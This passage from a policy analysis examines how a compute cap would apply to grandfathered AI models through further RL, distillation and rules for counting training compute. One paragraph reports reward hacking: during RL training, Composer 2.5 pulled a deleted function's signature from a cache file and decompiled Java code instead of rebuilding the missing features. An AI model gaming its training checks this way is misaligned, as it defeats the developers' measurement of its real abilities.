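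Later work is less clear about the flattening. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of their runs. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over those steps. When the runs continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened. Both curves predicted results in mathematics well but were less reliable for coding and planning.

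On the straight line, a developer gains as much from going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP as from going from 10^25 to 10^26. Cutting a post-cutoff allowance from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore remove 90% of the compute but only the gain from the last tenfold increase. If the S-curve is right and the model is already near its ceiling, the cut would matter even less.

Both curves describe training on a fixed set of problems. Once the model solves most of them, a developer can start a new round with harder ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained a model on ordinary mathematics problems and then on problems made by combining two of them. The second round raised the score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, by 9.7%, and a third round on combinations of three raised the overall average by a further 2.0%. Composer also began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected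 and created harder ones, with 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the work.

The supply of good tasks therefore limits RL much as the supply of text limits pretraining. Models also learn to cheat, and a developer who doesn't notice uses compute to train the wrong skill. Cursor found Composer 2.5 recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and on another occasion decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

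Gains in one subject may not carry over to others. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. An RL allowance could make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it better at everything.

### New abilities or latent ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it use abilities it already has. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Solutions that appear only after many attempts count as latent here.

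The main evidence for the view that RL draws out latent abilities came from Yue and colleagues in 2025. They compared models before and after RL and found that the trained models did better when given a few attempts, but the base models matched or beat them when given many. RL had apparently made the models produce known solutions more often and lose some rare ones. Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year after training for longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on varied reasoning tasks, using 16,000 chip-hours, and reported that it used solution strategies the base model lacked.

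Cheng and colleagues have since found both results in the same models. RL most often raised success on the first attempt but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, RL raised their 14-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

They also compared the model's strategies on 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the latent view predicts. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues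 also prove, for a simplified model of the process, that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

The best-controlled experiment suggests that whether RL extends what a model can do depends on the difficulty of the tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. RL never improved the success rate within 128 attempts on problems of that length. It improved that rate by up to 42% on longer problems, provided that the RL tasks took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Those gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could hardly ever solve.

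Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RL could carry arithmetic skills over to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The transfer failed when the new setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, and succeeded when it made up 1%. They argue that RL can combine a model's existing skills into new solutions but can't supply a missing skill.

Evidence from chess suggests the same. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles, where they could measure the probability a model gave to every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The rate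 at which the larger models solved a puzzle within 16 attempts barely changed.

The stage at which RL begins may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying RL directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised the success rate on school mathematics problems, both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. When the model first learned from written examples, RL mainly made it more reliable at problems it could already solve. The developer of a grandfathered model might therefore gain more by starting from an early checkpoint than from the finished product, if the exemption covers both. RL can still widen the range of problems a finished product solves, though. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, average and best-of-several performance rose together during RL, without the trade-off that Yue and colleagues described.

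The evidence suggests that RL mostly draws out latent abilities where pretraining was thorough, but can also build new combinations of abilities just beyond that range. Zhang and colleagues point out that the process can repeat, because tasks that were out of reach become suitable for training as the model improves. Nobody has shown how much a long series of such rounds could improve a very large model.

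If RL mainly draws out abilities a model already has, a grandfathered model's potential would be largely fixed at the cutoff, and regulators could estimate it by letting the model make thousands of attempts at dangerous tasks. A cap on FLOP would be a poor barrier, however, because anyone with the weights could draw out those abilities later, perhaps with little compute. If RL builds new abilities, tests at the cutoff would understate what the model could become, and the size of the post-cutoff compute allowance would matter more.

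Limits on RL could be worthwhile even if the latent view is entirely right. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is of little use where each failure has serious consequences or where nobody can tell which attempt worked. Raising the rate to one in two makes it a practical tool. The increase matters less where success is easy to test, as with a computer-checked proof or an attempt to break into a copy of a program, because a user can run the model a thousand times.

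### Whether a stronger base gains more

RL has few rewards to learn from if the base model almost never succeeds. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models this mathematically. In the model, RL starts with a plateau and speeds up only once successes become more frequent. A better base model can skip some or all of the plateau.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of the base model directly by combining different amounts of pretraining and RL in chess models of up to 680 million parameters. Models with a lower loss after pretraining scored higher at the same level of RL compute, and this relationship became almost perfectly regular as RL compute grew. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster during RL, while network size had a weaker effect on the rate of improvement. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language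 model, using checkpoints taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This agrees with Cursor's experiment on continued pretraining.

A stronger base can also have less left to gain. Shen and colleagues saw improvement slow when good models neared the top score on easy puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues found no gain within 128 attempts on problems that pretraining had covered well. These results are consistent if a strong base learns faster on hard tasks and has little to learn on easy ones. Its developer would then need enough hard tasks to benefit from the faster learning.

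A larger model also needs more computation for every rollout token. Large has four times as many parameters as Middle, so the same compute allowance covers a quarter as many tokens. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the better base model more than made up for this. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much RL compute. The two models also differ in design and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

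The results on dividing compute between pretraining and RL matter most for a newcomer. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL grew with the total budget, and a fitted formula put it at about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. The formula covers budgets only up to 10^21 FLOP, but if the 28% share also held at the scale of the cap, a newcomer with 10^26 FLOP would use 7.2×10^25 for pretraining and 2.8×10^25 for RL. Large's developer has already pretrained its model and could use an equal allowance entirely for RL, which would give it 3.6 times as much RL on a base with seven times the pretraining compute. The newcomer could narrow the gap with better algorithms, but Large's developer would still gain far more from using its allowance for RL than for the 20% extension of pretraining.

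## Distillation from a grandfathered model into a new one

Unlike further pretraining and RL, distillation leaves Large unchanged, so it would remain possible even if a rule froze Large at the cutoff. The result depends on how much of Large's ability passes to the student, the new model trained under the cap. If little does, the student is a cheaper and weaker version of Large, but if enough does, it could be better than any model the cap was meant to allow.

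### Learning from text and from probabilities

The simplest method is to have the teacher write text and train the student on it like any other text. Anyone who can send the teacher questions and save the answers can do this, so a rival company may need only a customer account.

The other main method uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Suppose a text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Ordinary pretraining shows the student only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, and the student learns to match the whole list, including which wrong answers are plausible. The loss for one token is

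loss = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v)

where v runs over all possible tokens, q(v) is the teacher's probability for a token and p(v) is the student's. In ordinary pretraining, q is 1 for the token that really came next and 0 for every other. This method requires the teacher's weights or an interface that returns probabilities, and it is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A partial list may be enough: the students in *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) learned from the teacher's probabilities for 16 candidate tokens at each position.

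In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a form of RL in which the teacher supplies the reward. Every token gets its own score, whereas ordinary RL often has just one for a whole rollout.

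On-policy distillation requires the teacher to run throughout the student's training. With the other methods, a developer can store the teacher's text or probabilities in advance and could keep using them after a regulator ordered Large to be switched off.

### Older estimates of the saving

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators assume a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds a new model from an old one. Their examples include TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, and Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The tenfold figure assumes that a student a tenth of its teacher's size needs a tenth of the compute and can be about as capable, but a small student may be less capable than its teacher. In their comparisons of models with equal performance, the best distilled models used 60% less compute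 than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold saving.

### What the scaling experiments found

The largest controlled study comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. The results fit this formula to within about 1%:

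L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α′ + B / D_S^β′)^γ′

L_S is the student's loss and L_T the teacher's. L̃_S is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. N_S is the number of parameters in the student, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining symbols are positive constants. The last factor shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. The two factors before it measure how hard the teacher is to imitate, and they grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the rest. When the teacher is too much better than the student, the rise outweighs the fall and the student gets worse, which is called the capacity gap.

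Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation beats ordinary pretraining only if the student's compute stays below a limit, which is higher for larger students, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer who had to train a teacher for a single student would do better to use all the compute on the student. A grandfathered teacher meets the second condition because it has already been trained. The researchers did not test distillation through teacher-generated text, which DeepSeek used to make smaller models from R1, but they expect their broader findings to apply.

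One can estimate the saving from results in Lu and Liu's *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). They trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using a mix of ordinary pretraining and distillation, and paired it with 24 teachers. The table shows the student's improvement over the same model without a teacher. Perplexity measures prediction error and falls as the loss falls.

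| Teacher | Teacher's compute relative to the student's | Lower perplexity, same kind of text | Lower perplexity, other texts | Higher accuracy on 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 5 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 28 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

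Lu and Liu also trained models of the student's size on more tokens without a teacher. Interpolating between those models' results suggests that the student in the second row did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 68 to 78 billion tokens. Using the teacher therefore had about the same effect as increasing the amount of training 1.4 to 1.6 times, far less than tenfold. Even this estimate is slightly optimistic, because they tried six mixes for each teacher and reported the best one for each kind of test.

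A teacher no better than the student produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement in the second row. Under a cap, anyone could lawfully train such a teacher, so some of the benefit of distillation does not require a grandfathered model. The teacher in the last row had the most compute but raised accuracy less than those in the second and third rows, which is an example of the capacity gap.

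The two studies differ on what makes a good teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss matters, however the developer achieved it. Lu and Liu found the same for text similar to the training data, but on other text, smaller teachers helped more than larger ones with the same loss. Later work on mathematics also found that a larger teacher can bring little benefit. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned about as well from a 4-billion-parameter teacher as from one with 14 billion. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with similar scores and found that the student learned more from the one whose reasoning was closer to its own.

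### Large as the teacher

Suppose the student has 500 billion parameters, a quarter of Large's 2 trillion. With the whole cap of 10^26 FLOP, it can train on 33 trillion tokens. Large and this student resemble the pair in the second row of Lu and Liu's table, where the teacher has 4.7 times the student's parameters and five times its compute. If the same gain held, the student would perform like an ordinary model trained with 1.4×10^26 to 1.6×10^26 FLOP, far short of Large's 5×10^26. This is a very long extrapolation, because Lu and Liu's student used about 5×10^20 FLOP, 1/200,000 of the cap.

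The teacher also uses computation. Large needs about two operations per parameter, or 4×10^12 FLOP, to read a token and give probabilities for the next, while training the student on that token takes 3×10^12. Over 33 trillion tokens, Large would use 1.3×10^26 FLOP, more than the student's entire training. If a rule counted that computation as part of the student's training, the developer could train on only 14 trillion tokens with Large. At Lu and Liu's rate of gain, those would be equivalent to 20 to 23 trillion ordinary tokens, so the developer would do better to train on 33 trillion tokens without Large.

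A developer could avoid most of this computation by using Large for only a small part of the training, to teach particular skills. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, a student's average success rate on a mathematics test rose from 18.5% to 29.4% within the first 100 steps of distillation. Such gains can be much larger than a general saving of 1.4 to 1.6 times would suggest, but they are in one subject.

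### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Students often do better than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues measured several such cases, even though their formula for the student's loss always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss and so cannot predict them. In most of the experiments, though, the student was the larger or better-trained model.

In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) took models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained a copy of each with RL on mathematics problems, and used these experts to teach the copies without RL training. Students always outperformed teachers smaller than themselves. The smallest expert solved 39.8% of the test problems, and its 14-billion-parameter student solved 77.7%. However, that student had started above 70%, so most of its lead came from its own pretraining. With a 14-billion-parameter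 expert as the teacher, the student reached 87.3%.

Large, by contrast, is bigger than its student. Bao and colleagues found that bigger teachers help more, but only up to about the student's size. Their smallest student peaked at 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and at 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. If this pattern holds, Large would teach no better than an equally skilled model of the student's size. But nobody could lawfully train such a model with the same compute after the cutoff, so Large might still be the best teacher available.

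Smaller students can sometimes outperform stronger teachers on narrow tasks. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) reports this for agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. Students sometimes performed best partway through training, and further imitation then made them less likely to repeat choices that had worked. A developer would need to test the student often and stop training when it performs best.

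The student can surpass Large more reliably if a checker filters Large's answers. If Large solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 97%. A developer can discard the failures and train the student on correct solutions to nearly all such problems. These solutions are much better examples than Large's average answer. This works best where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics and coding.

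When another model checks the answers, its judgement limits how much the student can improve. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained students on pairs of answers, with GPT-4o as both the teacher and the judge of which answer was better. A small Mistral model's win rate rose from 33% to 77%, but its average rating stayed below the teacher's, at 4.13 against 4.66. Because GPT-4o was judging its own students, these ratings are weak evidence of whether a student could become better than GPT-4o.

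Developers also combine several teachers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a student trained with seven specialists, each of which scored the student's work in its own subject. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with one teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness and safety. The aim is a single model that keeps each specialist's strength, so the main gain is in breadth. This matters for a cap because the specialists' compute adds up. A developer could make seven copies of a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP and give each copy another 5×10^25 FLOP of RL. Each specialist would be exactly at the cap, but one student could learn from all seven, which together draw on 4×10^26 FLOP, without any need for a grandfathered model.

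A developer can also train the student with RL directly. When Bao and colleagues used a teacher and student of the same size, distillation brought the student to within half a percentage point of what direct RL achieved. When the student was large and the teacher weak, direct RL beat every form of distillation. So distillation can replace RL that a developer has already done on another model, but going further takes new RL. Distilling from Large first could give the student a higher success rate at the start of that RL, but the compute for the new RL would come out of the student's own allowance under the cap.

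### When students become teachers

If a student could outperform its teacher and then teach an even better student, a developer could repeat the cycle indefinitely without any single run exceeding the cap. Bao and colleagues tested such chains by applying RL only to the smallest model, then passing the skill of this expert up through larger models. Every chain did worse than teaching the final student directly from the expert. At 14 billion parameters, the full chain reached 76.8% and direct teaching 77.7%. One intermediate student scored 53.0%, well above the expert's 39.8%, but was still the worse teacher for the next model. Bao and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues had earlier found chains helpful in chess, so the result may not hold in every domain.

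In other experiments, which repeat distillation on one student, the gains fade quickly. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of mathematics problems at the start and 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after each of four rounds. *Ask to Distill* (2026) kept the teacher fixed, generated new questions for each of three rounds, and found that the first round gave most of the benefit. In *CycleDistill* (2025), translation quality often levelled off or fell by the third cycle, possibly because the models trained on earlier mistakes.

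One argument for expecting more comes from *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026). It proposes a loop where the teacher is a running average of the student, so both improve together. The better teacher then writes harder problems and checks the answers more accurately. The loop could keep going if the checking improves, but if the model accepts its own mistakes, they enter the next round's data.

Epoch AI's simple model of recycling, in which a fixed share of the earlier compute carries over, shows when a cycle would be worthwhile under a cap. If a full run at the cap again counts as 1 unit of compute, Large starts with 5 and each student adds 1 of its own. Lu and Liu's results imply that about a tenth of the earlier compute carries over.

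| Model | A tenth carries over | Half carries over | Nine tenths carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First student | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Second student, taught by the first | 1.15 | 2.75 | 5.95 |
| Third student, taught by the second | 1.12 | 2.38 | 6.36 |
| Limit after many rounds | 1.11 | 2 | 10 |

The first student passes Large only if more than four fifths carries over. If less carries over, each generation is worse than the last, and the developer should keep returning to Large. The table leaves out better algorithms, checkers and new RL, any of which could add ability that no teacher had.

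### Cheaper copies or a higher maximum

There is good evidence that distillation can spread existing ability. A student with a quarter of Large's parameters needs about a quarter of the computation for each token, so the same chips could process about four times as many tokens. The student would be weaker than Large overall, but it could come close in the subjects the developer focused on when teaching it. Companies that never trained a large model could also benefit if they can buy Large's answers or download its weights.

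There is much less reason to think that distillation alone would raise the highest capability available. In pretraining, the measured gain from a stronger teacher is far too small to bring a capped student up to Large, and repeated cycles have so far levelled off within a few rounds. Better algorithms would probably have a bigger effect. If they improve threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a fresh run at the cap overtakes Large after about a year and a half. The estimated gain from distillation would bring that date forward by only about four to five months.

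Mathematics, programming and other subjects with reliable checkers are the most likely exceptions. A student could learn from Large's best solutions and then surpass Large through its own RL. Nobody has tested this with models near Large's size, and Large would probably gain more from the same RL if the rules allowed it.

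## Which computation counts as training, and how it can be measured

A student model trained on Large's answers may have used half the cap or nearly six times that cap, depending on whose computation a regulator counts. Several laws already define training compute, but their definitions were designed for thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting. A moderate error in the total rarely matters for those thresholds, but under a cap it can determine whether a model is legal.

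### Counting by default

Erben and colleagues wanted a definition that would still work as training methods change, so they proposed that developers count computation by default instead of following a fixed list. Computation that directly updates the final model's parameters counts. So does computation used to create training inputs that depend on the model's current state, because another developer could not easily reuse those inputs for a different model.

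That second provision covers most of RL. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only parameter updates would miss more than 99% of that computation. Erben and colleagues count the search because the positions it reached were useful mainly to the version of the program that produced them. A language model's rollouts count for the same reason.

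If a separate model scores the rollouts, its scoring counts but its own earlier training does not. If the two models improve each other during training, though, the training of both counts. Scores for a stored collection of answers don't count, since any developer could reuse them. Preparing Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, involved both counted and uncounted work. Erben and colleagues exclude the computation other models used to write and grade answers. They include the computation an earlier version of Tülu used to calculate its own probabilities for those answers, because the results were useless for any other model. Together with the updates, the included work came to about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's original training, and it raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

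Erben and colleagues would also count the computation of a teacher's probabilities, but their own test supports this only in part. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student has just written, so the scores depend on the student's current state. When the teacher computes probabilities for a fixed set of documents, the results are the same whatever the student has learned, and a developer can store them for use with other students. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation still needs separate treatment. Whether this computation counts matters because producing probabilities for a student's whole training run could take Large more FLOP than the entire cap.

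Erben and colleagues treat combined models less consistently. When a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, they count the compute of any shared base once and add what each model used separately. When a developer turns existing models into the experts of a mixture-of-experts network, they count only the largest total among those models. The previous section's seven specialists share a base and are each exactly at the cap. Averaging their parameters would produce a model that counts as 4×10^26 FLOP, four times the cap, while making them into seven experts would produce one that counts as only 10^26 before any further training. Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use the mixture-of-experts rule to hide compute, but they have seen no evidence that anyone does and would reconsider the rule if that changed.

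### Text that a teacher wrote in advance

The largest gap concerns stored text. Erben and colleagues would exclude both the computation a model uses to write reusable text and the computation used to train that model. They reason that such text resembles any other dataset because it keeps its value after the training run, it can help many models, and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it or whether a person did. They also want to treat a company that generates its own text the same as one that buys it.

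Suppose the student trains on 17 trillion tokens, using 5×10^25 FLOP in total. Large generated 10 trillion tokens for this training, and the developer kept the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 10 trillion took 4×10^25 FLOP, nearly as much as the student's own training. None of that generation counts under the default rule. If Large had instead scored the student's text during training, the scoring would have counted, so the rule gives developers a reason to prefer stored text.

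A developer could rearrange some RL in the same way. The model could write answers for several weeks, a program could save the correct ones, and the developer could train on them later. The answers would come from the model's current state, as rollouts do, but the developer could also use them to train other models, as it could with a dataset. The framework doesn't make clear whether generating these answers counts as training. A drafter could settle this by counting all text that a developer generates for training, including any it discards.

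### What existing laws count

The European Union's AI Act comes close to that approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act's explanatory text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, that total includes the compute a developer uses to make the model more capable "prior to deployment", whether by pretraining it, fine-tuning it or generating synthetic data for it.

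The phrase "prior to deployment" is hard to apply to a grandfathered model, which people are already using. A regulator could treat each updated version as a new deployment and count all the computation that preceded it, while a company could argue that training after the first release falls outside the definition. Anyone adapting this definition for a cap would need to remove the phrase or define deployment separately for each version.

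In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer trains on generated text that is not public, the compute used to generate it counts, including the compute used for text the developer discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. When a developer merges models or starts from existing parameters, the compute used to produce those models or parameters also counts.

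Developers may leave out computation used for safety tests, for experiments whose results they discard and for training models that score answers, as well as "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". They also need not count computation that produced publicly accessible text, since that text "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". The count for the student that learns from Large's text would therefore be 9×10^25 FLOP if the developer kept the text private and 5×10^25 FLOP if it published the text. Under a cap, publishing would leave the developer another 4×10^25 FLOP for training, but it would also give every other developer a set of Large's answers for free.

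California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is clearer about later training. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises the count as the original run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a cap used this formula, developers could not restart a model's count at the cutoff. Orrick's summary does not mention text from other models or distillation.

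New York first treated distillation differently. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it had a separate category for models "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that this covered smaller models trained with a frontier model or its output. The student that learns from Large would have fallen into this category because of its teacher, with no need to add the two models' compute together.

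New York appears to have dropped that category before the law takes effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed an amendment in March 2026 and that the law applies from 1 January 2027. The final text follows California's definition of the models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. These laws therefore treat fine-tuning and RL in broadly the same way, but give little guidance on counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total.

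### Counting a model's whole causal history

The strictest alternative is to add up all the computation in a model's causal history, meaning everything that contributed to it directly or indirectly. The total would include the training of the base model, any teacher, every model that wrote part of the training text, and the models that those had learned from. The table compares the results for the student above.

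| Rule | Student's own training | Large's writing | Large's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 5×10^25 | Not counted | Not counted | 5×10^25 |
| European Commission, private text | 5×10^25 | 4×10^25 | Not counted | 9×10^25 |
| European Commission, public text | 5×10^25 | Not counted | Not counted | 5×10^25 |
| Whole causal history | 5×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 5×10^26 | 5.9×10^26 |

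Only the last rule puts the student over the cap of 10^26 FLOP. It also prevents the developer from using seven specialists to get around the cap, since their training would count however the developer combined them.

Read literally, the rule would put nearly any new model trained on recent web text over the cap, regardless of what it learned from the pages that other models wrote. Suppose a newcomer trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOP on public web pages, a few of which Large wrote. The newcomer never used Large and may not know which pages it wrote. The rule still adds Large's 5×10^26 FLOP, which makes the new model illegal. If nine other models of Large's size also wrote some of the pages, and no two of the ten share a base, the rule adds 5×10^27 FLOP in total.

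Even a careful developer could not always work out the total compute. UltraFeedback, a public collection of model answers, came from 17 models, and Erben and colleagues note that many of those models' developers have never disclosed how much compute they used. Someone who trains on UltraFeedback would have to guess most of the compute that went into producing it.

One version of the rule would not require developers to trace material that they can prove existed before September 2021, before chatbots had begun to fill the web with text. A newcomer could then train lawfully on old archives, but its model would contain no information about later events unless the developer found newer text with a provable human origin. Large has already been trained on newer text and would retain that information. The exception would make the rule workable but would increase the advantage of grandfathered models.

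Counting only a share of a teacher's training toward each student would avoid the absurd totals, but the share is hard to choose. It could depend on how much of the teacher's writing the student's developer used. If Large has written 1,000 trillion tokens for all its users and this developer ordered 10 trillion, 1% of Large's training, or 5×10^24 FLOP, would count toward the student. The distillation experiments in the previous section suggest that about a tenth of a teacher's compute carries over to its student, which would justify a share ten times larger. A fixed share of a tenth would be simple to apply, but it would rest on experiments with models far smaller than Large, and it would be too low in mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the teacher's best solutions.

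Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably convert the compute used to train one model into the ability it passes to another. The original New York approach avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a developer deliberately trained on a frontier model's output. A cap could forbid or license such training. Inspectors would then need records of which models a developer had queried and what it did with the answers, but they would not have to trace every page on the web.

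### Estimating the total

Once a regulator has decided what counts, a developer can estimate the total from the hardware or from the model. The hardware estimate is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 10% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. For later training, the main uncertainty in such an estimate is the share of peak speed the chips achieve. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed the 40% common in pretraining, would estimate 4×10^26 FLOP for the same work.

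As a rule of thumb, the parameter estimate counts six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token the model generates. Some developers freeze most of a model's parameters and train only a few. This still takes about four operations per parameter for each training token, because the software has to run the text through the frozen parameters and work back through them.

The rule of thumb undercounts the computation for training on long texts because it omits the work of relating each token to earlier ones. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the rule of thumb gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25. The error could be much larger for RL on rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend the detailed calculation if training uses mainly texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

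Number formats also complicate measurement, because halving the precision of the numbers a chip works with usually doubles its speed. Erben and colleagues and the European Commission count operations equally at any precision, so an inspector who estimates operations from a chip's peak speed has to know which format the developer used. Erben and colleagues are less consistent on BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest lowering the multiplier from 6 to as little as 0.16 for such models, based on savings in electricity rather than a count of operations. Under a cap, this would let a developer train on nearly 38 times as many tokens.

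Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based compute estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They would require every developer to report both estimates, which would then be averaged. Their main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), but the guidance in their annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the estimates are 8.5×10^25 and 1.19×10^26 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.006×10^26 and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^25, so with a cap of 10^26 FLOP the model would be over the limit only under the geometric mean. A drafter would have to choose one, and preferably set developers' planning targets somewhat below the cap.

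### Margins that could hide an entire allowance

To limit paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave small items untracked if they total less than 20% of a model's training compute. The regulator could still ask about a particular technique. They chose 20% because it is close to the uncertainty that remains after averaging the two estimates, and because thresholds for different duties usually differ by factors of ten.

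The exception exempts far too much computation when the model is grandfathered. Large starts with 5×10^26 FLOP. If its developer adds 10^26, the addition is only 17% of the new total, and the developer might claim that it needs no detailed tracking. The addition stays below 20% of the total until it reaches 1.25×10^26 FLOP, which is more than anyone else may use to train a complete model.

The error margin in the European Commission's guidelines creates the same problem. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. For Large at the cutoff, 30% is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, so an inspector who compared its total before and after further training could miss a full allowance. The remedy is to measure computation after the cutoff separately. A 30% margin on an addition of 10^26 FLOP is 3×10^25 FLOP, which is still large but much smaller than the addition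 itself. The tracking exception should likewise apply to a share of the added computation, not of the model's lifetime total.

### Checking a developer's declaration

An inspector can check a developer's two estimates against each other. A developer who understates the total would have to falsify both consistently to avoid detection. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is reasonable for finding models that belong in a different regulatory class, but a cap needs a much narrower tolerance. Otherwise, a run that used several times the limit could pass unquestioned. Electricity use can provide a third estimate if the records separate the training cluster from the rest of the site.

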